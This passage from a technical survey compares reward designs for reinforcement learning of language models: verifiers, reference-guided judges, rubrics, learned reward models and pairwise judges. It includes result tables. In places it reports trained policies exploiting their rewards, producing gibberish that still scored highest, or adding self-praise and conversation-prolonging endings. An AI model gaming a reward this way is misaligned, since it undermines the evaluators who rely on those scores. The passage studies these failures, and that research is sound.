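The simplest design uses a yes-or-no judgment. Su and colleagues' verifier reads the question, the reference and the last line of the response, and outputs whether the two answers match. The reward is either 1 or 0, or a soft score close to the verifier's probability of "yes". Unlike a binary reward, a soft score distinguishes a match the verifier gives a 55% probability from one it gives 95%. *Generative Verifiers* had already used the probability of "yes" to score maths solutions without a reference.

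Su and colleagues wanted to train on exam questions whose answers are hard to check with rules. In their data, only 60.3% of the maths problems and 45.4% of the questions from other subjects had a single-term numerical answer that a rule could check. They took college-level multiple-choice questions from at least 48 subjects, removed the wrong options, and kept the right one as the reference. They then used a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to judge 160,000 responses from a policy in training, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model to reproduce those judgments.

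The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on these subjects after training with three reinforcement learning algorithms related to GRPO. The model scored 15.0% before training and 23.1% after SFT.

| Reward | REINFORCE | REINFORCE++ | RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response contains the reference | 24.2 | 25.0 | 26.3 |
| Word overlap with the reference | 20.3 | 21.4 | 16.6 |
| 7B verifier, yes or no | 27.3 | 29.1 | 28.1 |
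| 7B verifier, soft score | 31.2 | 29.0 | 30.0 |

The verifier did better than the rule throughout. Its soft score helped with two of the three algorithms but made no difference on maths, probably because the verifier was nearly always certain there. As the training set grew from 20,000 to 100,000 questions, accuracy with the yes-or-no verifier rose from 30.8% to 35.0%, while accuracy with the rule fell from 26.2% to 16.9%.

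The same 72B model labeled the verifier's training data and graded the test answers, so the verifier may outperform the rule partly because it learned that model's grading patterns. GPT-4o's grades closely matched the 72B model's (Cohen's kappa above 0.86), which makes a large distortion unlikely. The version published in 2026 reports that the gains carry over to seven benchmarks outside the training data.

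In *General-Reasoner*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a smaller verifier, with 1.5 billion parameters, that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. When the reference is "4.9 J", it accepts the equivalent "4.9 N·m", which a rule rejects. Of 50,000 answers that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct, the small verifier accepted 78.7% and the rule only 22.2%. This comparison doesn't measure how often either accepts wrong answers, and those errors matter more once a policy learns to exploit them.

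The verifier recognizes more than three times as many correct answers as the rule, but training with it had only a small effect. After 120 steps on the same data, a 4B model scored 60.1% on MMLU-Pro when trained with the verifier and 58.1% when trained with the rule, and the difference on maths was 0.4 points. Missing correct answers mostly slows learning down, because the policy can still learn from the ones that the rule accepts. But the rule-trained model stopped improving at around step 60, so the gap might have grown in a longer run.

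These verifiers extend RLVR to many more subjects, but only to questions with one right answer.

### A grade with the reference in view

For open-ended tasks, a judge can instead use the reference as a benchmark to grade a response, typically from 1 to 10, and the trainer rescales the grade to between 0 and 1. The judge can also read two responses alongside the reference and choose the better one. The report on *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a large open model, describes a version of this in production. For tasks that no program can check, a reward model compares each response with a fixed reference, and the reward is based on the response's win rate.

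*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most careful evidence that a reference improves the judge. Eleven open models judged pairs of responses that people had already compared, drawn from five datasets. GPT-4o wrote the references. The judges picked the response people preferred 73.7% of the time with a good prompt and no reference, and 79.1% of the time with a reference.

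The wording of the prompt mattered about as much as the reference. Two earlier prompts that supplied a reference with little guidance on using it reached only 74.0% and 74.8%. In their prompt, Shi and colleagues instruct the judge to check facts, especially numbers, against the reference and to mark down content that goes beyond it. A prompt for simply choosing the response more similar to the reference reached 77.7%.

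Weak judges gained the most from a reference. Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 61.2% to 69.6%, while Llama-3.1-70B's rose only from 85.6% to 85.9% and Qwen2.5-14B's fell slightly. A reference from a stronger model seems to help largely by giving the judge knowledge it lacks. If so, today's best models would gain little from references they could have written themselves, though they might still gain from an expert's. In a smaller test on deliberately misleading pairs, references edited by people improved even the frontier judges of the time.

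Shi and colleagues then used such judges for training. They fine-tuned two models on 60,000 references from DeepSeek-V3, which cost about $40 to generate. Each fine-tuned model wrote five responses to every prompt and judged all ten pairs itself. They then trained each model on its best and worst responses using direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one without a separate reward model. All rows below SFT start from the fine-tuned model.

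| Training | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen2.5-7B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on references | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| DPO, ROUGE | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| DPO, BERTScore | 58.8 | 53.0 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| DPO, own judgment, no reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| DPO, own judgment with reference | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
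| DPO, 8B reward model | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

Judging with the reference beats ROUGE and BERTScore by a wide margin on AlpacaEval 2 and performs about as well as a reward model that needed preference data. But the model gets at least 70% of this improvement over SFT when it judges its own responses without a reference. Showing it the reference adds 2.3 to 5.6 points, and the smallest of these gains is within the benchmark's margin of error.

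The extra gain was large for both models on coding and maths prompts. On creative prompts, it was considerable for Llama but smaller for Qwen. This is roughly what the factual account of references predicts, since a reference is a much firmer guide to the right number than to how a poem should go.

With weaker references, from GPT-4o-mini instead of DeepSeek-V3, judging with the reference beat judging without it by 16.6 points on Arena-Hard but only 1.8 on AlpacaEval 2. The Arena-Hard score, 58.3, was almost the same as with DeepSeek-V3's references, while the AlpacaEval 2 score was nearly 30 points lower. Modest references can evidently still help a judge, but it is unclear from these results how much.

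### Turning the reference into a rubric

A single grade doesn't show which qualities of a response the judge rewarded. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead has a language model read the prompt and its reference and write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. In practice, the rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria. Each criterion must make sense without outside knowledge, so that a small judge model can apply it.

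Every criterion belongs to one of four classes, with fixed weights: essential (1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) and pitfall (0.9), which covers mistakes to avoid. The explicit version of the reward has the judge check each criterion separately and adds up the weights of those that the response meets:

$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if response y to prompt x meets criterion j and 0 if not. In the implicit version, the judge sees the whole rubric, with the class labels, and gives one grade from 1 to 10.

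Gunjal and colleagues prove that RLVR is a special case of rubric-based reward. With one criterion (k = 1), a weight of 1, and a check for whether the answer matches the stored one, the formula reduces to $r = c_1$, the ordinary verifiable reward. The proof is a single substitution and concerns only the form of the reward. RLVR is reliable because a program computes $c_1$, and that reason doesn't apply when a language model scores the rubric.

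One of the medical rubrics illustrates the formula. The question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65 kg patient with dangerously acidic blood and a base deficit (a measure of the acidity) of 40. The reference calculates the full correction as 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents (mEq) but recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting too fast can cause harm.

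Suppose one rollout restates the patient's values, works out 780 mEq step by step, and recommends giving all of it. Another recommends 150 mEq and explains that a faster correction would be risky, but shows no calculation.

| Criterion | Weight | Full dose | Partial dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains why the first correction is partial | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
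| Shows the steps leading to 780 mEq | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Interprets the base deficit as severe, needing caution | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Avoids ignoring the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| **Reward** | | **2.4/5.3 = 0.45** | **2.6/5.3 = 0.49** |

The rollout that recommends five times the safe dose scores within 0.04 of the one that gets the dose right. If it added that a deficit of 40 is severe and calls for caution, its reward would rise to 0.51 and overtake the safe answer's. A strict judge might deny it credit for the steps, because under the original criterion the adjusted dose should follow them. The rubric-writing prompt defines an essential criterion as one whose absence makes the response invalid, but with a weighted sum, a response that misses one only loses a point.

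The published rubric has two other faults. The reference omits the patient's carbon dioxide and bicarbonate levels, so under a strict reading it fails the criterion about blood values. Running each reference through its own checks, as Jiang and colleagues do, can reveal this kind of mismatch. Also, Gunjal and colleagues state that they phrase pitfalls positively, so that meeting one earns credit, but the last criterion originally begins "Does not mention the risks". Since that criterion has a weight of +0.9, a judge that took it literally would reward a response for leaving out the risks.

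### Explicit weights, implicit grades and generic criteria

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 20,000 medical prompts, and separately on about 20,000 science prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The implicit grade did best overall. It improved the HealthBench score by up to 31% in relative terms, and the score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, by 7%, compared with a plain 1-to-10 grade that used neither rubric nor reference.

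The fixed weights performed worse, and the bicarbonate example suggests a reason. A judge that sees the whole rubric can decide that a dangerous dose outweighs three correct steps, while the sum treats every criterion as independent. The weights may also contribute little. In a separate test, removing the class labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls left it unchanged. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%, so a wide range of criteria seems to matter more than ranking them. The explicit sum does let a developer see which criteria earned the reward.

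Generic criteria did worse than criteria written for each prompt. One version required every response to be correct, complete, concise and helpful. These criteria are reasonable, but they don't include facts specific to the prompt, such as that 780 mEq is the wrong dose.

To separate the effect of the rubric from that of the reference, Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

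| Training | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4 |
| Plain grade | 23.9 |
| Grade with reference | 31.7 |
| Rubric written without reference | 32.0 |
| Rubric written from reference | 35.9 |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8 |

In Gunjal and colleagues' table, the weakest rubric variant scores 32.0 and grading with a reference scores 31.7. This is a tie, although they write that the rubric variant significantly surpasses grading with a reference. They also report 35.9% in one comparison and 37.2% in another for what looks like the same set-up, so differences of about a point mean little, including the lead over the physicians' rubrics.

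Adding a reference to a plain grade gains 7.8 points, and adding a rubric gains 8.1. Adding both gains 12.0, less than the sum, which suggests that they supply some of the same information. Both give a fairly weak judge information about what a good answer to the particular question contains. Even the rubric written without a reference came from a more capable model than the judge, OpenAI's o3-mini.

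Using a better model to write the rubric did not make up for the lack of a reference. Without a reference, rubrics from six models, from Qwen2.5-7B to GPT-4o, led to scores between 31.1% and 34.2%, and the 7B model's rubrics did about as well as the 72B model's. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gets the missing knowledge from a research agent, which gathers evidence on the question before the model derives the criteria from that evidence.

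HealthBench scores responses against rubrics, which favors policies trained on rubrics, and the same model judged responses in both training and testing. The policies also improved on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test, which shows that they learned more than how to satisfy a checklist. The advantage is less clear outside medicine and science. On Jiang and colleagues' general prompts, a judge with a rubric did no better than a reward model.

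### References from the policy's own answers

Many prompts have no reference, and hiring experts to write one is expensive. *Compute as Teacher* (Jayalath, Goel and colleagues, 2026) makes a substitute from the rollouts that GRPO already samples. A frozen copy of the starting policy takes all eight rollouts for a prompt, without the prompt itself, and combines them into one response, the pseudo-reference. The same copy then writes at least five yes-or-no criteria from the pseudo-reference. GPT-4o checks every rollout against each criterion, and a rollout's reward is the share of criteria it meets.

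In one example, a user asks how to manage mild high blood pressure. The criteria are that the response acknowledges the symptoms, suggests changes in diet and exercise, recommends seeing a professional, avoids a definite diagnosis, and is empathetic. A rollout that meets every criterion except the one against a definite diagnosis scores 4/5 = 0.8.

The method relies on the rollouts making different mistakes. If six of eight rollouts mention a drug interaction, the combined response can include it, and the two that left it out lose credit. On HealthBench, combining rollouts beat every method Jayalath and colleagues tried for selecting a single one. The table shows HealthBench scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for three small models. Every score has a standard error of about 0.01.

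| | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Combining eight rollouts, no training | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| SFT on pseudo-references | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| RL, "equivalent to the pseudo-reference?" | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| RL, rubric from pseudo-reference | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| RL, physicians' rubric | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.40 |

Training with these rubrics did about as well as training with the physicians' rubrics, and it used no human answers or criteria. The trained policies also beat the combined responses they had learned from, while writing one response instead of nine. The pseudo-reference contributed to these results, since the score fell from 0.38 to 0.34 when the Llama model wrote its rubrics from the question alone.

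The fourth row shows most clearly that yes-or-no matching doesn't suit open-ended tasks. The judge, told to be strict, decided whether a rollout was semantically equivalent to the pseudo-reference, and the Llama model ended up far worse than it started. But yes-or-no matching is a weak baseline to compare rubrics with. Jayalath and colleagues did not test a 1-to-10 grade against the pseudo-reference. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiment, such a grade against a reference was a much stronger baseline than a grade without one.

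The approach can't take the policy far beyond what its rollouts already contain. If all eight rollouts recommend the wrong dose, the pseudo-reference will probably recommend it too, and the rubric will reward it. On maths problems, where answers can be checked, combining eight wrong rollouts gave the right answer on only about 1% of questions. Improvement also stops by itself, because the rollouts become more alike during training and leave less disagreement to learn from. By the end of training, combining rollouts gave responses hardly better than a single rollout.

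Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *From General Reward to Targeted Reward*, handle missing references differently. They reward a long informative text for how completely and accurately it covers a set of specific questions. They report a 20% improvement in open models and better results than with a general LLM judge.

### Rubrics that change during training

A rubric written before training gets less useful as the policy improves. If every rollout for a prompt meets a criterion, that criterion adds the same amount to every reward, and GRPO subtracts it with the group mean. The fixed weights then no longer reflect how strongly each criterion affects the update. Suppose all eight rollouts on the bicarbonate question meet every criterion, except that four miss the optional one. The rewards are 1 and 5.0/5.3 ≈ 0.94, and after division by the standard deviation the advantages are +1 and −1. An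 essential criterion would have produced the same advantages if it had been the only one missed, by the same four rollouts.

Several methods from autumn 2026 try to keep rubrics informative during training. *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) revises the rubric as the policy comes to satisfy its criteria, and reports gains on video scripts, other writing and general benchmarks. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) compares rollouts written with and without the rubric in view. The difference indicates which criteria the policy can meet but doesn't yet meet without seeing them, and the method adjusts the rubric accordingly.

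*MatrixReward* (2026) changes the weights. It compares the rollouts in a group on each criterion, then sets the weights based on how widely the results spread, how much the criteria overlap, and how important each criterion is for the prompt. This addresses the problem of satisfied criteria, although results can also spread because the judge applies a criterion inconsistently. *EvoRS* (2026) points out that most adaptive methods change only the criteria, not the procedure that turns them into a reward.

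Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, go further and drop the reference. They object that a rubric made from a reference describes one ideal answer, which suits medicine or law better than tasks where the right trade-off depends on context. They also doubt that a judge can give absolute scores that mean the same thing from one prompt to the next. Their judge works on two responses at a time. It identifies how they differ, writes weighted criteria for those differences under a general guideline, and gives each criterion a verdict v from −2 (much worse) to 2 (much better). The score is the weighted average:

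$$s = \frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

In the kidney example, the judge might compare the longer accurate answer with the dangerous one and write two criteria, accuracy about whether the cyst is cancer (weight 4) and brevity (weight 1). Verdicts of +2 on accuracy and −1 on brevity give the accurate answer a score of (8 − 1)/5 = 1.4. RLVRR's checks had ranked the dangerous answer higher. During training, the judge compares one rollout, picked at random, with each of the others in its group, so a group of eight needs seven comparisons instead of the 28 needed to cover every pair. Programs still check whatever they can, such as word limits.

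Jia and colleagues report that their system scored highest on four benchmarks that test how well a judge's choices match known preferences or correct answers, ahead of ordinary reward models and models trained to judge. Using the system in place of a reward model also improved the policies they trained. The system needs no reference but does use human preferences, because they refined the general guideline until the verdicts it produced agreed with people's on about 2,000 pairs of responses.

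## Learned reward models that use no reference

A learned reward model relies more heavily on people's preferences than the Open Rubric System does. The argument for it is that preferences capture aspects of quality that no single example can. A reader can judge which of two condolence letters is better without an example letter, weighing warmth, tact and length together. A reward model trained on many such choices can give a high score to an answer that looks nothing like a reference or improves on it. BLEU and RLVRR cannot reward that improvement because they give their top scores to responses that match the reference.

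Most reward models learn from pairs through the Bradley–Terry model. It converts the scores r of two responses, a and b, into the probability that a person prefers a:

$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big)$$

Training raises the probability that the network assigns to the choices people made. If the network scores the kind paraphrase about the kidney cyst at 2 and the dangerous answer at −1, the predicted probability that people prefer the paraphrase is σ(3) ≈ 0.95. Only the difference between the scores affects this probability, so a score of 2 means nothing by itself. This does no harm in GRPO, which subtracts the group mean anyway.

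Proponents also argue that people usually prefer correct answers, so a reward model that predicts preferences well must have learned a lot about what is correct. This argument is harder to defend for specialist questions, because a reward model can penalize the incorrect 780 mEq dose of bicarbonate only if it has learned enough medicine. A judge with the reference can read the correct dose there.

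### Varying the prompts and the reward separately

Yin and colleagues provide the most careful evidence for reward models, because they varied the prompts and the reward separately. Other comparisons between verifiable rewards and reward models usually change both together, so they can't show which one matters. The main runs all trained Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO on 5,000 prompts, with 15 passes over the prompts and one response per prompt in each pass.

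The prompts were competition maths problems, web questions on many subjects with short reference answers, and ordinary chat requests. A program checked the maths answers, and Ma and colleagues' small verifier model checked the web answers. The reward model was Skywork-Reward-V2 with 8 billion parameters, the same one that Jiang and colleagues compared with RLVRR. MBPP in the table is a set of short programming tasks.

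| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | MBPP | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.6 | 44.1 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths | Program | 79.8 | 61.1 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Web | Verifier model | 77.6 | 62.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Maths | Reward model | 78.8 | 57.6 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web | Reward model | 78.6 | 56.1 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 56.4 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The choice of prompts affects AlpacaEval 2 scores about as much as the choice of reward. On web prompts, replacing the program with the reward model adds 12.7 points, and moving from web to chat prompts adds another 13.4. On maths prompts, replacing the program adds only 4.4 points, probably because solutions to a competition problem differ too little, apart from the final result, for the reward model to improve writing much.

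Much of the improvement on Arena-Hard needed neither chat prompts nor a reward model. Training the base model on maths, with a program providing the reward, raised its score from 26.5 to 64.2. The base model hit the length limit on about a quarter of Arena-Hard prompts and the maths-trained model on 3%, so part of this gain came from learning to finish an answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which is already an assistant, gained almost nothing from this maths training (26.0 to 27.2), while training on chat prompts with the reward model raised its score to 45.9.

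The pattern also held on Qwen3-8B-Base. Training on chat prompts with the reward model gave scores of 63.6 on AlpacaEval 2 and 85.1 on Arena-Hard, compared with 35.6 and 69.0 for training on maths prompts scored by a program. On MATH500, the chat run scored 81.0 and the maths run scored 82.4.

With a different judge, the scores fell but the ranking stayed the same. The main results used Qwen2-72B-Instruct, an older model, as the judge. When Gemini 3.8 Flash graded the 4B models instead, the chat-trained model fell from 61.2 to 21.9 on AlpacaEval 2, and the maths-trained model fell from 29.9 to 8.9. On Arena-Hard, their scores became 40.5 and 32.8. The reward model still has an advantage, but the claim that a 4B model beats GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 depends on the judge.

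Yin and colleagues conclude that gains on open-ended benchmarks require a reward model, but their runs support only the narrower claim that training with a reward model on chat prompts beats training with answer-checking on short-answer questions. None of their runs combines chat prompts with BLEU, RLVRR, a likelihood reward or a judge given a reference. The closest is SFT on 5,000 chat conversations, which scored 2.6 on AlpacaEval 2 and 12.6 on Arena-Hard, worse than no training. This is probably due more to the choice of conversations than to any weakness of references. When Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 references from GPT-4o-mini, its Arena-Hard score rose from 8.9 to 53.2.

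### Does the reward model encode correctness?

The maths scores suggest that it does. The model trained on chat prompts used no stored answers, yet it solved only three fewer of the 500 MATH500 problems than the model trained by checking its answers against stored ones.

But only 4.4% of the chat prompts, about 220, were about maths or statistics, so the reward model had few chances to reward correct maths. More likely, reinforcement learning made the base model more reliable at what it could already do some of the time. On 90 AIME problems, the chat-trained model was right in 11.7% of attempts and the base model in 7.7%. With 32 attempts at each problem, the chat-trained model solved 33 problems (36.7%) and the base model solved 30 (33.3%).

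Yin and colleagues attribute the MATH500 gain to better reasoning, because reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of responses to about 20% while formatting errors were rare throughout. But they counted responses that got stuck in repetition as reasoning errors, so a model that only stopped repeating itself would also appear to reason better.

The run with maths prompts and the reward model is better evidence, because the reward model scored thousands of solutions without seeing the answers and the policy reached 78.8%. But the study has no run with a random reward, which would show how much of this gain depends on the scores. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments on open-ended prompts, a random reward raised Qwen2.5-3B's score on a maths test from 54.0 to 59.7, and the reward model raised it to 59.6. Neither helped the 7B model. Good maths scores after training with a reward model are therefore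 weak evidence that the reward model can recognize correct maths.

### Thinking before answering

The main experiment in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* was controlled, unlike the comparison with BLEU-trained models. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen trained Llama and Qwen models on about 7,500 real user requests with an earlier Skywork reward model. In one version the policy writes a plan before responding, and in the other it responds immediately. The reward model scores only the response, so a plan raises the reward only if it improves the response.

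The table shows averages over three chat benchmarks, one of which is scored from −100 to 100. The team first fine-tuned each model on 6,000 responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash, except in the last two rows.

| Starting model | Before RL, no plan | Before RL, plan | After RL, no plan | After RL, plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 | 11.5 | 32.1 | 35.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.0 | 18.8 | 31.0 | 34.7 |
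| Llama-3.1-8B assistant | 18.5 | 19.4 | 35.8 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B assistant | 17.1 | 21.1 | 31.8 | 39.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no SFT | −28.4 | −28.7 | 9.8 | 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no SFT | −19.8 | −20.8 | 23.5 | 29.0 |

Planning leads in every row. In the first two rows, its lead was larger before reinforcement learning than after, so SFT on Gemini's plans explains the lead there. In the other four, the lead grew by 3 to 7 points during reinforcement learning. The highest scores also depend on references of a kind, because the models learned to copy Gemini's 6,000 responses, which are good example answers.

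Reasoning grew longer during training with the learned reward model, whereas under likelihood rewards, reasoning about long answers shrank to a few tokens. The fine-tuned Llama base model normally planned for about 260 tokens, and limiting the plan to fewer than 128 tokens lowered its chat average from 35.4 to 27.2. When the reward model scored the plan along with the response, the average over all seven benchmarks fell from 42.1 to 36.4, probably because preference data contains few plans to learn from.

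The choice of reward model mattered more than planning. The planning model's chat average was 14.8 with the weakest of three reward models built on the same 8B network, 35.4 with the standard one and 39.0 with a newer Skywork version. Yin and colleagues found that 3B and 4B reward models trained on the same preferences as their 8B one did about as well on Arena-Hard, but about 7 points worse on AlpacaEval 2. Together, these results suggest that the quality of the preference data matters more than network size.

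Chat scores improved, but some other scores fell. With the newer reward model, the planning model's score on MMLU-Redux, a corrected test of general knowledge, fell from 61.1 before reinforcement learning to 47.7, though its score on a test of obscure facts rose slightly. With the standard reward model, the IFEval score fell from 56.0 to 36.4. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute this drop to the reward model, which can't reliably detect whether a response obeys an instruction such as "do not use commas". RLVRR's large lead on IFEval is consistent with that explanation.

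Fifty blind human comparisons favored planning in 62% of cases, or 31 of 50, which could easily be chance.

### Comparing rollouts with each other

A reward model can also fail badly. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-32B-Base on Chinese writing prompts with a reward model that scored one response at a time. Some of the trained model's responses became gibberish, but it still got the highest score of any model they tested on WritingBench, a public benchmark.

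Their alternative is a judge that reads two responses together, writes principles suited to the pair, criticizes both responses, and scores each from 0 to 10. People had already chosen the better response in each training pair, so the team could train the judge itself with a verifiable reward. The reward was 1 when the preferred response scored at least two points higher, proportionally less when its lead was smaller, and −1 when it scored lower.

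To train the policy, the method picks one rollout from each group at random as a temporary standard. Rollouts that the judge scores higher than the standard get an advantage of +1, and the rest get −1. For example, the third best of eight rollouts gets +1 if the standard is one of the five worse rollouts, and −1 if it is one of the two better ones or the rollout itself. Its expected advantage is (5 − 3)/8 = +0.25. A single comparison is noisy, but better rollouts get higher advantages on average. Unlike a fixed reference, the standard improves along with the policy. If nearly every comparison in a group comes out the same way, the trainer discards the prompt.

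| Start | Reward | WritingBench | In-house score | Length | Self-explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Single scores | 8.87 | 2.83 | 1,872 | 417 |
| Base model | Pairwise judge | 8.29 | 3.84 | 1,292 | 58 |
| Fine-tuned model | Single scores | 8.77 | 3.69 | – | – |
| Fine-tuned model | Pairwise judge | 8.68 | 3.93 | – | – |

The self-explanation column shows the average length of the passages in which a response praises or justifies itself. The pairwise method nearly eliminates them.

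However, the pairwise judge agreed with people less often on creative writing, 57.5% of the time compared with 64.7% for the model that gives single scores. As with BLEU, agreement with human preferences did not predict which reward would train the better policy.

The comparison changes both the update rule and the reward, so we can't tell which one helped. The in-house score also comes from another learned reward model, although its scores agreed well with human ratings. When people compared the two versions of the fine-tuned model on 166 prompts, they rated the pairwise version better on 28, worse on 18 and equal on 120, a difference too small to establish which is better. The evidence for pairwise judging is strongest for the base model, where it prevented an obvious collapse.

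### Introducing criteria one at a time

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) also compares rollouts in pairs, but uses no preference data. The judge is a frozen copy of the starting policy. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues rely on the idea that judging a story is easier than writing one, which they tested by having Qwen3 models pick the best of several of their own stories. GPT-5.2 preferred the selected stories to single attempts more than half the time, and the advantage grew with the number of stories to choose from.

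They also trained models on one criterion at a time, such as plot coherence. Performance on that criterion kept improving, but overall story quality peaked after about 100 steps and then declined. Their method therefore adds a new criterion every 100 steps. The newest gets half the weight and the earlier ones share the other half. With k criteria active and G rollouts in the group, the reward for rollout i is

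$$R_i = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{W_i^{(k)}}{G-1} + \sum_{m=1}^{k-1}\frac{1}{2(k-1)}\cdot\frac{W_i^{(m)}}{G-1}$$

where $W_i^{(m)}$ is the number of other rollouts it beats on criterion m. With only one criterion, the reward is just its win rate. Suppose four criteria are active and a story beats six of its seven rivals on the newest criterion and three of seven on each of the others. Its reward is 0.5 × 6/7 + 0.5 × 3/7 ≈ 0.64.

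The table's first two columns show how often GPT-5.2 preferred the trained Qwen3-4B model's stories to the original model's. The third shows a score out of 100 on a separate writing benchmark.

| Training | FictionBench | Creative Writing v3 | LechMazur |
|---|---|---|---|
| All criteria, single grades | 57.5 | 61.1 | 80.3 |
| All criteria, pairs | 69.6 | 68.2 | 82.0 |
| Added gradually, single grades | 55.7 | 61.4 | 79.6 |
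| Added gradually, pairs | 73.9 | 69.3 | 80.9 |

Most of the benefit comes from judging in pairs. Adding the criteria gradually gains another 4.3 points on FictionBench and 1.1 on Creative Writing v3, but loses 1.1 on the third benchmark. The order of the criteria matters more, with three random orders scoring between 73.9 and 81.0 on FictionBench and between 51.4 and 72.1 on Creative Writing v3. The 51.4 is barely better than the untrained model's score, although Motwani and colleagues describe performance as strong across orders. In a human evaluation larger than most in this field, three professional annotators compared 500 pairs each and preferred the trained model's stories 70.5% of the time, but the evaluation compared them only with the original model's.

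On HealthBench, introducing criteria gradually mattered more than pairwise judging. The full method improved the score by 14.6%, compared with 13.4% with single grades and 8.3% with a fixed rubric. It also slightly beat training on a separate rubric for each prompt, which gained 13.5%. Gunjal and colleagues, by contrast, had found that generic criteria do worse than specific ones. However, Motwani and colleagues derived their 13 criteria from HealthBench's own rubrics, so the criteria were not entirely generic.

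Pairwise judging takes more compute as criteria are added. Eight rollouts make 28 pairs, so 13 criteria require 364 judgments per prompt. The team suggests running tournaments instead of comparing every pair.

### Preference pairs as multiple-choice questions

*Auditable-Choice Reframing Unlocks RL-Based Verification for Open-Ended Tasks* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) converts preference data into two-choice questions that a program can check. The policy sees a prompt with two responses in random order, reasons about them, and answers A or B. The program gives it a reward of 1 if it picks the response that the dataset marks as better and 0 if not. The check is exact, but it only tests whether the policy can recognize a better response, so any improvement in its writing has to carry over from practice at judging.

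They trained a 14B reasoning model on about 20,000 such questions and 20,000 ordinary prompts whose responses a reward model scored. Its average across eight benchmarks rose from 32.70 to 38.69, the 5.99-point gain the paper emphasizes. Training on only the ordinary prompts with the reward model reached 36.28, so the multiple-choice questions added 2.4 points, more than half of which came from AlpacaEval 2. Adding the same extra prompts without the response pairs, and scoring rollouts with the reward model, gave only 34.86, so the extra prompts alone don't explain the gain.

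Longer answers don't explain it either. On AlpacaEval 2 the responses averaged 329 words, against 326 with the reward model alone, and the reasoning before them was shorter.

Zhang and colleagues did not train on multiple-choice questions alone, so it is unclear whether the method works without a reward model. The method also uses references, because the preferred response in each pair is a good example answer to the same prompt. The policy learns to recognize that answer instead of imitating it.

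### The costs, and a direct comparison

Preference data is the largest cost of a reward model. Jia and colleagues had about 200,000 preference pairs, including 30,000 for writing. Developers who can download a suitable reward model avoid this cost, but those working in a new language or specialty may have to collect the preferences themselves.

The reward model adds a modest amount of computation. On the same maths prompts, Yin and colleagues' run took 3.0 hours with the reward model and 2.6 hours with the program.

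Length bias is harder to remove. On AlpacaEval 2, Yin and colleagues' chat-trained model wrote a median of 729 tokens, while the models trained by checking answers wrote about 440. Length alone doesn't explain the chat-trained model's advantage, because it still led the maths-trained model on Arena-Hard by 77.0 to 62.8 after a correction for length and formatting. Other habits also developed in Bhaskar and colleagues' experiments. The share of responses that ended by trying to prolong the conversation rose by 18 percentage points without planning and 23 with it. Self-praise rose by 11 points without planning and 22 with it.

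Jiang and colleagues compared the same 8B reward model with reference-derived rewards, and only RLVRR beat it, by about two points on average. This shows that large open-ended gains don't require a reward model. It is weaker evidence that references are better, because Jiang's group also designed RLVRR, and much of its lead on base models came from explicit constraints. But on Qwen assistants, RLVRR also led by 2.0 to 3.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and by more than 2 on Arena-Hard.

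Running RLVRR on Yin and colleagues' 5,000 chat prompts with their training recipe would provide the missing comparison. At Jiang and colleagues' prices, preparing the references and checks would cost less than $15.

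## How content, style and their weights trade off

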